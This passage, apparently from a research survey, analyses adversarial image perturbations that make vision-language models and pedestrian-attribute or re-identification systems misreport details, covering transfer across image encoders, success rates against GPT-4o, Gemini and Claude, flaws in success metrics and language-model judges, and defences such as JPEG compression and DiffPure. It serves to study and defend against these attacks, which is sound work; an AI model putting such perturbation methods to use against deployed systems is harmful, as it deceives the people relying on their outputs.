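Each attack's results differed by at most about 3 points across the three models that use EVA-CLIP, a variant of CLIP, as their image encoder. InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA share the same language model, but the three older attacks did 20 to 46 points worse on LLaVA than on the other two. A model's image encoder therefore predicts its vulnerability much better than its language model does.

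This pattern is weaker for attacks on single details. IPGA-R succeeded much less often with MiniGPT-4 than with BLIP-2 or InstructBLIP. An attack that changes one detail moves the features only slightly, so its success probably depends more on how the later parts of the model use those features.

SGHA-Attack closes the gap on LLaVA mainly by matching features in three intermediate layers of the surrogate's encoder as well as in its final output. Adding intermediate-layer matching to the text target raised success on LLaVA from 27.6% to 92.9%. Wang and colleagues argue that attacks on the final output alone overfit the surrogate. Another possible reason for the gap is that LLaVA's language model receives features for separate image patches, not CLIP's final vector for the whole image. An attack that only moves the final vector can therefore leave much of LLaVA's input unchanged, even if the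 surrogate has exactly the same encoder.

### What fine-tuning does to a shared encoder

A common origin does not guarantee that an attack will transfer if developers later trained the encoder for another task. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP alongside DenseCLIP, a version fine-tuned to detect objects, and ZegCLIP, a version that labels every pixel. It defines the success rate as the share of a model's score that the attack removes. The table gives this rate in percent for CLIP on finding the right caption and DenseCLIP on detecting objects, with a budget of 8/255.

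| Attack | CLIP | DenseCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP | 99.8 | 15.8 |
| PGD on DenseCLIP | 9.0 | 100 |
| Both losses at once | 15.7 | 100 |
| DenseCLIP first, then CLIP | 99.5 | 78.8 |

Attacks on CLIP had little effect on DenseCLIP, and vice versa, although DenseCLIP started out as CLIP. Liu and colleagues write that attacks computed on fine-grained tasks often transfer better, but here the attack on DenseCLIP transferred slightly worse than the attack on CLIP.

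Adding the two losses together produced a perturbation that still barely affected CLIP. Liu and colleagues explain that the gradients from the two models often point in different directions and that the detection task dominates. The detection task could also dominate simply because its loss has much larger gradients, which would determine most of the combined direction even if the two gradients were unrelated. Rescaling both gradients to the same length before adding them would help distinguish these explanations.

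Their solution is to attack the models in stages, first using 6/255 of the budget on DenseCLIP and then 2/255 on CLIP. Reversing the order with the same split left 98.0% success on DenseCLIP but only 14.5% on CLIP, because the larger perturbation for DenseCLIP overwrote the smaller one. CLIP is so easy to fool that 2/255 is enough if it is attacked last. A larger budget for CLIP can also weaken the attack on DenseCLIP. With 4/255 for DenseCLIP, raising CLIP's share from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered success on DenseCLIP from 64.2% to 45.8%.

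The paper's headline success rates are 89.15% for DenseCLIP and 83.30% for ZegCLIP, but these are averages that include the attack on the original CLIP. On DenseCLIP alone, the rate was 78.8%, and on ZegCLIP alone it was 74.9%. (The comparison of different orders gives 89.8% for DenseCLIP with what appear to be the same settings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The staged attack also uses gradients from both models, so it shows that one perturbation can fool two known models with conflicting weaknesses, but not that it will fool an unseen one. The low transfer between CLIP and DenseCLIP matters more for attacks on attributes, because a system trained to locate or label details may have different weaknesses from the encoder it was built on.

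### Words as a guide for the attack

Shared encoders cannot explain every case of transfer, because many of AP-Attack's victim models were convolutional networks with no connection to CLIP. The idea that text makes attacks more general comes from a series of earlier perturbation generators that also used CLIP's text encoder.

Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *GAMA*, attacked classifiers of scenes with several objects. They wrote descriptions of pairs of objects that occur together, such as "a photo depicts cat and dog". For each training picture $x$, the algorithm samples some of these descriptions and picks the one that fits the picture worst:

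$$t^-=\arg\min_{t}\ \cos\big(f(x),t\big)$$

For a picture of a sofa and a bottle, $t^-$ might represent the text "car and bicycle". The generator learns to move the surrogate's features towards $t^-$ and away from those of the clean picture, while another loss moves them away from CLIP's image vector. Aich and colleagues reason that a perturbation will work better on unseen models if it moves the features away from both the surrogate's and CLIP's representations of the picture. GAMA caused about 16% more misclassifications than earlier generators when both the victim model's architecture and its data were unseen.

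It is unclear, however, how much GAMA depends on the meaning of its text prompts. The surrogate is an ordinary classifier whose features were never aligned with CLIP's text vectors, so moving those features towards the vector for "car and bicycle" doesn't necessarily make the surrogate more likely to label the picture as a car. Replacing the text vectors with random ones would show how much the words matter.

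*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong et al., 2024) uses text to specify the class that the victim should predict. Earlier generators that could target many classes received only a class number or a one-hot vector. Neither encodes that a dog is more like a wolf than a teapot, so everything the generator learns about dogs comes from the surrogate's classifications. The new generator, CGNC, instead receives CLIP's vector for "a photo of a dog". CGNC improved the success rate by 21.46% in one test where the surrogate and victim had different architectures. But it also has new layers for combining text with image features, so the text may not account for all of the improvement. The loss does not use CLIP and still depends only on whether the surrogate classifies the image as a dog.

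In PDCL-Attack (2024), Yang and colleagues replaced the fixed words "a photo of a" before each class name with 16 learned vectors. Their loss worked better than GAMA's even with the fixed words, and the learned vectors improved the results further. They conjecture that this is because CLIP's text features represent classes well and learning the prompt makes those features more general.

All three attacks target objects or classes, but CGNC could take "a red coat" as input as easily as "a dog". The resulting perturbation might not transfer, because text alone is not an especially good target. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the image target worked better than the text target on every model in the first table, and by 33 points on LLaVA. One possible reason is the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors.

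### Why a generated target picture can mislead

A picture target also has a drawback, because it contains details the attacker didn't ask for. If an attacker asks an image generator for a dog, the generator has to choose a breed and a background, and the attack then tries to reproduce both. *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a target picture for "a luggage cart topped with lots of luggage". After an attack that used only this picture, the victim model described a sailboat mast and a faint, distorted cityscape.

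Huang and colleagues attacked 200 photographs with a mixture of 70% image gradient and 30% text gradient. The two gradients had a negative cosine similarity for 15.5% of the photographs at the first step, 76.5% by step 150 and 83.5% by step 299. They suggest that the attack first establishes the general meaning, which both targets share, and then works on textures and other details that are relevant only to the image target.

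The rise is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Ignoring the pixel limit, an attack on a weighted mixture settles where

$$0.7\,g_I+0.3\,g_T=0$$

with $g_I$ for the image gradient and $g_T$ for the text gradient. At that point, the gradients are exactly opposed. Any two targets that the picture can't fully satisfy together will therefore come into conflict as the attack converges, even if the target picture has no irrelevant details. A fairer test would compare target pictures with plain and cluttered backgrounds.

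The fix is a projection like the one Mahmood and Elhamifar used for overlapping labels. Whenever the two gradients conflict, it removes the part of the image gradient that opposes the text gradient.

Suppose the text gradient is (1, 0) and the image gradient is (−0.5, 1). The plain mixture is (−0.05, 0.7), which moves slightly against the text gradient. Removing the conflicting part changes the image gradient to (0, 1) and the mixture to (0.3, 0.7).

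On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with a text target alone, 82% with an image target alone, 92% with both combined, and 96% when conflicts between them were also removed. Most of the gain over a single target therefore came from using both.

Wang and colleagues deal with irrelevant details differently. Their SGHA-Attack generates many pictures from the target text, keeps the five that match it best and pulls the attacked picture towards a weighted mixture of them. A cityscape that appears in only one of the five has less influence than the luggage that appears in all of them. On LLaVA, adding these pictures to the text target raised the attack's success rate from 27.6% to 66.1%.

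An attacker who wants to change one attribute can avoid many irrelevant details by using an edited copy of the original image as the target, as in Replace-then-Perturb, because only the edited part can introduce them.

### A pattern that crosses datasets but not models

ASL-PAR, the reusable pattern that Kong and colleagues trained to shift pedestrian attributes, shows that transfer can end abruptly. The pattern trained on PETA worked on versions of PromptPAR trained on other datasets. On PA100K, it lowered F1 to 43.29%, while the pattern trained on PA100K itself lowered it only to 51.42%. The datasets have different lists of attributes, but every version of PromptPAR uses the same frozen CLIP image encoder.

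An attack's effect also depends on the images used to train it. A pattern trained on MSP60K's mostly indoor scenes lowered F1 on PETA from 89.18% to 62.08%, while one trained on PETA itself lowered it to 43.29%.

In 2025, Kong and colleagues applied a pattern computed on PromptPAR to other recognisers, with almost no effect. The table gives F1 on MSP60K in percent.

| Recogniser | No attack | With the pattern |
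|---|---|---|
| PromptPAR | 68.32 | 48.58 |
| VTB | 65.00 | 63.79 |
| MambaPAR | 62.80 | 62.79 |

Kong and colleagues emphasise that MambaPAR uses Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, but sharing a general architecture isn't enough for the attack to carry over. VTB is a transformer like PromptPAR and lost only 1.2 points, a drop that random noise of the same strength might also have caused. Testing the pattern on another recogniser that uses CLIP's encoder would show whether transfer depends on the encoder.

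AP-Attack may have transferred much better than ASL-PAR partly because it used two surrogate models, while ASL-PAR's pattern was trained only against PromptPAR. Training ASL-PAR's pattern on PromptPAR and VTB together, then testing it on MambaPAR, would be an easy way to check this.

### On paper

Kong and colleagues also printed their small square of noise and photographed three people with and without it. PromptPAR's F1 fell from 80.78% without the square to 72.30% with it. In one example, the recogniser classified a long-haired woman under 30 as a man aged 30 to 45 wearing a hat.

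This is weak evidence for a physical attack. The score before the attack comes from only 12 of the 139 photographs, the ones taken without the square. The recogniser's mA on those 12 was 48.06%, about what it would get by ignoring the picture, although the average is distorted because many attributes never occur among the three people. Holding a sheet of paper also covers part of the body and changes what the person is carrying. A fair comparison would have the same people hold a sheet with a random pattern.

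### Commercial models

Developers of commercial VLMs usually don't disclose their vision encoders, so an attacker can't deliberately choose a matching surrogate. The table gives targeted success rates from three papers. TGGR is the attack by Huang and colleagues.

| Attack and year | Goal | Budget | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGA-R, 2025 | One false answer | 8/255 | 16.6% (GPT-4) | 8.2% (2.5) | not tested |
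| SGHA-Attack, 2026 | New caption | 8/255 | 20% (GPT-4o) | 8% (2.0) | 3% (3.5) |
| SGHA-Attack, 2026 | New caption | 16/255 | 79% (GPT-4o) | 67% (2.0) | 26% (3.5) |
| TGGR, 2026 | New caption | 16/255 | 96% (GPT-4o) | 86% (2.0) | not tested |

Only IPGA-R was meant to change a single detail. In one success, GPT-4 gave the wrong colour for a person's coat but still described the street correctly. Such successes were rare, whereas on the open models, where the surrogate had the victim's own encoder, IPGA-R succeeded between 52% and 86% of the time with the same budget. This drop would be expected if a shared encoder causes most of the transfer, though commercial models also differ in size, training and image processing.

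Cao and colleagues used 500 pictures, so the 16.6% on GPT-4 corresponds to 83 false answers. IPGA, the version without the penalty for changing other content, produced 75. On Gemini 2.5, the penalty seemed to make the attack less effective, with 41 false answers instead of 53. The older attacks in the comparison produced 40 to 52 false answers on GPT-4 and 27 to 31 on Gemini 2.5.

Both models still answered about nine in ten unrelated questions correctly under every attack that Cao and colleagues used. This may only mean that the attacks were too weak, which could also explain the partial failures of TokRA.

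The much higher success rates at 16/255 are for whole captions, and the larger budget only partly explains them. Wang and colleagues also increased the number of steps from 100 to 300. The rates also depend on how success is defined. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful if a language model rates the similarity between the victim's caption and the target text above 0.3. By this standard, the earlier M-Attack succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues require a complete match in meaning and found a 47% success rate for M-Attack with the same budget and number of steps, though on different pictures.

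Claude 3.5 was the hardest of the three models to steer, with 26% success at 16/255, but SGHA-Attack still made it misdescribe 67% of the pictures in some way. Wang and colleagues suspect that commercial systems' defences and image processing limit transfer. All the commercial models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures can't be used as estimates for late-2026 models.

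## How is success measured, and what do the measures miss?

The success rates on commercial models are hard to compare because each group of researchers counted something different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that rates can be compared only if the probabilities are the same kind of quantity and each rate measures its own probability accurately. A drug trial would break the first condition if it compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Their examples are attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, but the same problems arise with attacks on attribute recognition.

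### A drop in the ranking

Re-id researchers measure how high the right pictures rank. If a query has $R$ correct pictures in the gallery, at ranks $r_1<\dots<r_R$, its average precision is

$$AP=\frac1R\sum_{k=1}^{R}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

If a query has two correct pictures, at ranks 1 and 3, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%. If an attack pushes them down to ranks 4 and 10, the average precision falls to (1/4 + 2/10)/2, or 22.5%. The mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all queries.

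Bian and colleagues average the mAP of all the victim models (aAP) and report the share that the attack removes. In their hardest test, the mean drop rate was

$$mDR=\frac{aAP-aAP_{adv}}{aAP}=\frac{76.7-21.2}{76.7}=72.4\%$$

Despite its name, this is the drop in the models' mean mAP, so models that start with a high mAP count for more. Averaging the eight models' separate drops gives 73.4%. Neither figure shows how much the drops vary, from 55% for PAT, a vision transformer, to 88% for MuDeep, a convolutional network.

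Neither figure shows whether the system misread an attribute. Suppose two men both wear black coats, jeans and white trainers, and the system tells them apart by their build. An attack that makes the system confuse the two men can ruin the ranking without changing how it represents their clothes. The system can also mistake one man's trainers for boots and still find him by his build.

Attribute labels could narrow this gap. A re-id system doesn't output shoe types, but a researcher can use labels to check whether the top-ranked person wears the same kind of shoes as the person in the query. Suppose the shoes matched in 97% of searches before the attack and 40% after it, while two random people from the gallery match 38% of the time. The top result would then hardly depend on shoes. If the figure fell only to 80%, the attack would mostly have made the system confuse people who wear similar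 shoes.

The word clouds for the five pseudo-tokens don't provide this evidence, because the method always returns the two nearest words, even for a meaningless token. One could instead count how often the nearest word matches the labelled attribute across the whole test set, with and without the attack, but that would still describe the pseudo-tokens rather than the re-id system under attack.

### Wrong classes and wrong attributes

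The fooling rate that Shafiee and Elhamifar used counts only pictures that the classifier got right before the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use a simpler measure in a benchmark of over a hundred attacks. They count every attacked picture that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\text{fooling rate}=\frac{N_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{right before}}},\qquad \text{ASR}=\frac{N_{\text{wrong after}}}{N}$$

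If a classifier already gets 400 of 1,000 clean pictures wrong, an attack that changes none of its predictions has a fooling rate of 0% and an ASR of 40%. In the benchmark, most of the gradient-based attacks scored between 39% and 43% against a classifier trained to resist attacks, although their scores against an undefended network ranged from under 40% to over 80%. The resistant classifier probably got close to 40% of the pictures wrong without any attack.

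For attribute recognisers, the usual measures are mA, which gives equal weight to the presence and absence of each attribute, and F1. With $TP$ for correctly reported attributes, $FP$ for falsely reported ones and $FN$ for missed ones,

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, a photo might show a woman with a red coat, jeans, trainers, short hair and a backpack. After an attack, the recogniser might report a red coat, jeans, boots and long hair. Precision is then 2/4, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 44%. The F1 score doesn't show that the recogniser misidentified the shoes and hair but omitted the backpack.

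Precision and recall are slightly more informative when reported separately. An attack that only erased attributes would lower recall and leave precision high. Kong and colleagues' reusable pattern lowered precision on PETA from 89.0% to 46.7% and recall from 89.7% to 41.5%, so it made the recogniser report false attributes as well as miss true ones. But both measures are still averages, and they can't show whether the attack made the recogniser report leather shoes as trainers.

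### The false answer and the answers that should survive

For generative VLMs, Cao and colleagues give one point for each answer that matches the expected text. Let $\hat y_n$ be the model's answer to the attacked question about picture $n$, $y^*_n$ the attacker's chosen answer, $\hat z_n$ the answer to the unrelated question and $z_n$ the correct one. Then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac1N\sum_n \mathbf 1[\hat y_n=y^*_n],\qquad \text{CleanACC}=\frac1N\sum_n \mathbf 1[\hat z_n=z_n]$$

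An attacker who wants to change one detail needs both on the same picture. On BLIP-2, IPGA-R had an ASR of 83.3% and a CleanACC of 85.2%, but these averages don't show how often both held at once. That share, the joint rate $J$, can lie anywhere within

$$\max(0,\ \text{ASR}+\text{CleanACC}-1)\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min(\text{ASR},\ \text{CleanACC})$$

The attack produced the false answer on 887 of the 1,065 pictures and left the unrelated answer correct on 907, so the unrelated answer was wrong on 158. The attacker wanted both results on the same picture. If all 158 were among the 887, the attack achieved this on 729 pictures, or 68.5%. If none were, it did so on 83.3%. If the two results were independent, the rate would be 70.9%.

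The same bounds can settle some comparisons between attacks. The table gives the possible range of the joint rate in percent.

| Victim | IPGA-R | Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 68.5–83.3 | 42.6–60.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 71.8–85.8 | 47.0–70.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 41.0–66.9 | 30.5–64.7 |
| LLaVA | 42.2–65.5 | 25.8–61.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 35.8–52.4 | 25.5–51.6 |

On BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the lowest possible rate for IPGA-R is above the highest possible rate for Chain of Attack, so IPGA-R is better at changing one answer while preserving the other. On the other three models the ranges overlap, so only the joint rate itself could show which attack is better.

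The true rates may well be near the lower ends of these ranges. When a perturbation has little effect, the model still answers the unrelated question correctly but doesn't give the false answer, while a strong effect may make it get both questions wrong. This matters most when attacks rarely succeed. On GPT-4, IPGA-R produced false answers on 83 of 500 pictures, and CleanACC was 93.2%, but that figure mostly describes the 417 pictures on which the attack failed. The 34 wrong unrelated answers could all be on pictures where the attack succeeded, in which case the joint rate would be 9.8%, not 16.6%.

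Checking only one unrelated question is also a lenient test. If each of five other answers had an independent 85% chance of being unaffected by the attack, all five would be unaffected only 44% of the time.

### Which questions to ask

An attack can succeed with one wording of a question and fail with another. As a comparison for TokRA, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations that made Qwen3-VL name a chosen object when asked for the main object in the picture. This attack did well on that question and when the model was asked whether the chosen object was present. It did badly when the model was asked to describe the picture in a sentence or whether the original object was present. By their strict standard, its success rate stayed at around 24% as the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255. A test of an attack on a red coat should therefore include wordings the attacker didn't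 optimise for, and ask both "Is the coat blue?" and "Is the coat red?".

Zhang and colleagues also sort the results into four outcomes: unusable answers, no sign of the target, partial replacement and complete replacement. A plain success rate would group partial replacements (42.4% of pairs for TokRA at 4/255) with pictures on which the attack had no effect.

The unrelated questions need as much care. Cao and colleagues include yes/no questions, which a model can often get right by guessing, so CleanACC would stay above zero even if an attack destroyed the whole picture. Asking the same questions about a blank picture would show how far above zero it would stay.

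Cao and colleagues kept only questions that every open model answered correctly before the attack, which favours easy questions. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) applies a similar rule to image-text retrieval, counting only matches that were correct beforehand. On GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, CleanACC was between 89.6% and 93.4% under every attack, weak or strong, so ordinary inconsistency between tries could explain much of the loss.

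Correlated attributes make it harder to decide which of a model's other answers should stay the same after an attack. If an attack makes the model see a high-visibility jacket as a grey coat, the model can reasonably stop describing the wearer as a builder. Kong and colleagues suspected that overlaps of this kind weakened their attack on RAPv2. One way to account for them is to edit the original picture so that the coat really is grey, much as Jang and colleagues did when replacing objects, and ask the model the same questions about the edited and attacked pictures. Only differences between the two sets of answers would count as unintended damage.

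### Captions compared by CLIP

When an attack aims to make the model produce a chosen caption, researchers often use CLIP's text encoder to measure the cosine similarity between the model's caption and the target text. Cao and colleagues average this over five encoders. The similarity can be well above zero without an attack. BLIP-2's captions of clean pictures had an average similarity of 0.476 to randomly chosen target texts.

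Higher similarity doesn't always mean more success. Cao and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort each result into complete success, a merely wrong caption or failure, and counted only complete successes. The global version of IPGA had a higher similarity on InstructBLIP than on MiniGPT-4 (0.806 against 0.751) but a lower success rate (75.1% against 87.2%). Attacks on a single model can also rank differently on the two measures. On LLaVA, the text-target attack of Zhao and colleagues had a higher similarity than SU, an attack adapted from image classification (0.667 against 0.658), but a lower success rate (37.6% against 40.2%).

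The measure is probably even less suitable for attributes. "A woman in a red coat" and "a woman in a blue coat" differ by one word, so a caption that keeps the original colour could still score almost as high as one with the target colour.

### Language models as judges

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, show how much an attack's measured success rate depends on what a judge has to decide. They tried to make four small VLMs produce a chosen phrase, such as a web address, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers from before and after the attack. An automatic text comparison found that 66.4% of the answers had changed. A language model judged the change substantial in 46.6% of cases. Only 50 answers, or 0.76%, contained anything related to the phrase, and two contained the phrase itself.

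The gap may be unusually wide because the attack combined two existing methods, and the second seems to have lost most of the phrase's details. Part of the 66.4% was also only rewording. The text comparison counted every answer from Qwen2-VL-2B as changed, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56%. Still, a study that tried to make a model call a coat blue could have the same problem on a smaller scale if it counted any new answer about the colour as success.

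Liu and Lao write that they checked their judge against a human labeller, but the labeller they describe was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models' agreement on whether the phrase had got through was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that either was right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels, though for text. Of 6,642 chatbot answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, human labellers found only 1,437 harmful, about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) On a balanced sample, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. These error rates shouldn't be applied to attribute attacks, because deciding whether an answer says "blue" is much easier than deciding whether instructions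 are harmful. But the explanation probably still applies, which is that judges validated on ordinary answers can fail on the strange ones that attacks produce.

The researchers correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. If a judge reports 60% and four-fifths of those are real, the corrected rate is 48%. This leaves out the successes that the judge missed. With $m$ for the share of reported failures that were really successes, the full correction is

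$$\text{true rate}=\text{ASR}\times\text{precision}+(1-\text{ASR})\times m$$

If $m$ is 10%, the result is 52%. Estimating $m$ requires people to check some of the reported failures, which the audit left out because most of them would be uninformative.

False positives are a much bigger problem when an attack makes repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly reports success on 2% of failed attempts has a 64% chance ($1-0.98^{50}$) of doing so at least once in 50 independent failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that these errors especially benefited attacks that sample many answers and keep the best one. An attribute attack that tries many perturbations per picture would benefit in the same way.

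The judge in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) receives the clean picture and both of the victim's answers, but not the attacked picture, which might fool it too. As a further precaution, the judge has a different architecture from the victim. For attributes, researchers can often do without a judge by making the victim choose from a fixed list of colours or kinds of shoes. If answers are open-ended, they need to decide in advance whether "navy" counts as "blue". Zhang and colleagues instructed their judge to accept synonyms for an object but not broader or narrower terms.

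### Invisible to whom?

The budget ε is only a rough guide to whether a person will notice a perturbation. A pattern that changes every value by 8 levels and one that changes a few isolated pixels by 8 levels both satisfy ε = 8/255. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) distinguishes them by using the mean squared change. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}\Big(\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2\Big)$$

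where $d$ is the number of pixel values, and a higher figure means a fainter perturbation. Liu and Lao report about 25.2 decibels with a limit of 16/255. Changing every value by the full 16 levels would give 24.0, so their perturbations used most of the budget almost everywhere, with a root-mean-square change of about 14 levels.

PSNR doesn't account for where the noise is, although the same noise is easier to see in a clear sky than on gravel. Kong and colleagues inspected their own attacked pictures and found the noise hard to spot without the originals for comparison. A better test would mix the attacked pictures with clean pictures and pictures with random noise of the same strength, then show them to people who don't know which ones have been attacked.

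Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test perturbations with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store. Saving the attacked picture to a file before testing, for example as a PNG, ensures that the test uses a picture someone could submit.

### A protocol for one attribute

Suppose an attack is meant to make a VLM report red coats as blue. A test could go as follows:

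1. Collect pictures with human labels for the coat, the shoes and several other attributes. Ask about each attribute several times, keep the questions that the model consistently answers correctly, and report how many this excludes.
2. Prepare four versions of each picture: clean, attacked, edited so that the coat really is blue, and covered with random noise that changes every pixel value up or down by ε. Save them all as PNG files.
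3. Record the answers about the coat in a confusion table, with a row for each original colour and a column for each answer. Make a similar table for every other attribute.
4. Calculate the leakage to each of the other attributes.
5. Calculate the joint rate, counting a picture only if the model reports a blue coat and gets all the other answers right.
6. Repeat the test at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. If a language model judges the answers, have people check a sample of its reported successes and failures for each attack.

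Here are invented results for 200 red coats at 8/255. The clean row comes from asking once more after the questions have been selected.

| Picture | "Red" | "Blue" | Another colour | No coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 194 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Random noise | 191 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Attacked | 60 | 110 | 20 | 10 |

The attack succeeded on 55% of the pictures, compared with 1% for random noise. On another 15%, the model no longer reported a red coat but didn't report a blue one either. Results for green and black coats would show whether the attack works only on red coats or makes every coat look blue.

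For another attribute $j$, such as shoes, let $\hat a_j$ be the model's answer, $x_{edit}$ the edited picture and $r$ the random noise. The leakage is

$$L_j=\Pr\big[\hat a_j(x+\delta)\ne\hat a_j(x_{edit})\big]-\Pr\big[\hat a_j(x+r)\ne\hat a_j(x)\big]$$

If the answers about shoes differ in 12% of the attacked pictures and 4% of those with random noise, the leakage is 8 percentage points. Comparing the attacked picture with the one edited to show a blue coat accounts for conclusions the model would draw from the coat being blue.

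Suppose 110 of 200 attacks change the model's answer about a coat, and 77 of those leave all the other answers correct. The joint rate, which counts only attacks that do both, is then 77/200, or 38.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This rate could be highest at a medium perturbation budget, because a perturbation strong enough to change more of the coat answers may also make more of the other answers wrong.

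## Can attacked images be cleaned or corrected when they arrive?

The operator of a VLM usually can't tell which incoming pictures contain a perturbation, but can process every picture before the model answers. Some defences clean the pixels, while others correct the image embedding or adjust the text it is compared with. Each defence has to remove the attacker's changes without erasing the small details, such as the colour of a shoe, that attribute recognition depends on.

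### Rounding, compressing and repainting the pixels

Cao and colleagues tested IPGA-R, their attack on single details, against four cleaning methods:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. With 16 levels, which are 17 apart, a change from 112 to 120 disappears because both values round to 119. But a change from 120 to 128 becomes a change from 119 to 136, which is twice as large.
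- JPEG compression divides the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely.
- The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) is a network trained to turn attacked pictures back into clean ones.
- DiffPure adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

The table gives ASR and then CleanACC, in percent.

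| Defence | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 85.2 | 85.8 / 86.0 | 65.5 / 76.7 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 81.9 / 86.2 | 84.0 / 89.0 | 54.2 / 78.4 |
| JPEG | 22.2 / 65.1 | 21.0 / 93.5 | 13.7 / 83.4 |
| NRP | 15.8 / 92.6 | 16.5 / 94.5 | 10.0 / 82.4 |
| DiffPure | 6.9 / 91.5 | 6.1 / 91.1 | 5.8 / 81.2 |

Bit-depth reduction barely helps BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, probably because rounding enlarges some of the attack's pixel changes while removing others. JPEG compression, which almost any system can apply with almost no overhead, stops about three-quarters of the successful attacks. DiffPure stops more than 90% of them.

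After JPEG compression, BLIP-2's CleanACC was between 64% and 65% for IPGA-R and for both older attacks in the comparison. These similar scores suggest that the compression itself lowered BLIP-2's accuracy, but InstructBLIP, which uses the same type of image encoder, scored about 93% on the same questions. Testing BLIP-2 on compressed clean images would show whether the attacks contributed.

The same control would help in interpreting the DiffPure results. After purification, the older attacks were still counted as successful on about 4% of BLIP-2's questions. Some of these successes may be errors introduced by the purifier, since any wrong answer to a yes/no question is the one the attacker wanted. A diffusion model regenerates fine detail based on the images it was trained on, so it could easily alter a small logo or the pattern of a scarf.

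A defence can also achieve a low ASR without restoring the correct answer, because the model may give a different wrong one. Cao and colleagues report the accuracy of unrelated answers after each defence, but not how often the model returns to its original answer to the attacked question.

### Why JPEG hardly weakens AP-Attack

Bian and colleagues tested AP-Attack, their attack on person re-identification, against JPEG compression, randomisation (which randomly resizes and pads the picture) and a re-id model trained on attacked pictures. The attack removed 61.1% of the mean mAP across the three. (That figure uses a clean average of 80.0%, but the three clean scores average 79.3%, which gives 60.8%.)

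The adversarially trained model was the most robust but still lost 44% of its mAP. Randomisation and JPEG compression helped little. With JPEG compression, the re-id system BOT scored 27.8% under attack, compared with 22.0% without a defence, and the compression lowered its score on clean pictures by 1.6 points.

JPEG compression is the only defence that both groups tested, and their results were very different, probably in part because the attacks have different goals. IPGA-R succeeds only if the model gives one exact answer, so halving the perturbation may be enough to make it fail. AP-Attack only has to move the image vector far enough for other people to rank above the right person, and half of a large shift may still do that.

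But JPEG weakened some other destructive attacks on re-id much more, so the goal can't be the whole explanation. The table gives the share of BOT's mAP that each attack removed, calculated from Bian and colleagues' scores.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| AP-Attack | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Mis-Ranking | 45.8% | 38.9% |
| MUAP | 49.8% | 31.5% |
| MetaAttack | 69.2% | 30.9% |

AP-Attack and Mis-Ranking, which share a generator design, kept most of their effect after JPEG compression. MUAP and MetaAttack, which add a fixed pattern to every picture, lost much more. This may be because the generator produces coarser patterns, which JPEG preserves. Four attacks are too few to be sure, and the two groups' pictures may also have been compressed by different amounts.

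An easy way to test how much the attacker's goal matters would be to compress IPGA-R's images with JPEG and count every wrong answer to the attacked question, not just the one the attacker chose. If most answers were still wrong, JPEG would have stopped the attack from replacing the attribute but not from destroying it.

### A filter trained on the attack

Kong and colleagues built a defence specifically against ASL-PAR, their reusable pattern for attacking pedestrian attribute recognition. They placed a filter, a single convolutional layer, in front of PromptPAR's image encoder and trained the filter to undo the perturbation. They also made part of the text prompt trainable, so the attribute sentences could adapt to any distortion left in the image features.

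| PromptPAR on PETA | mA | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.76 | 89.18 |
| Attack, no defence | 48.25 | 43.29 |
| Attack, filter | 85.54 | 85.78 |
| Attack, adjusted prompt | 85.82 | 86.11 |

The recovery is impressive, but it isn't clear whether it came from the prompt alone or from the filter and prompt together. The paper's text describes the last row of the table as using both, while the table marks only the prompt. If the prompt alone achieved 85.82%, the filter would be unnecessary.

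The defence was also tested against an attack that is easy to counter, because ASL-PAR adds the same pattern to every picture and the defender can collect as many examples of it as needed. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is hard to deploy because it requires a large amount of noisy training data. They don't report whether it works on a second pattern trained from a different random start, or how it affects accuracy on clean pictures.

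It may carry over to similar patterns, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position and so can't just memorise the pattern and subtract it. The layer has to suppress something more general, such as the pattern's texture. But a perturbation computed separately for each picture, like IPGA-R's, might have a very different texture.

### Pushing the image vector off its false position

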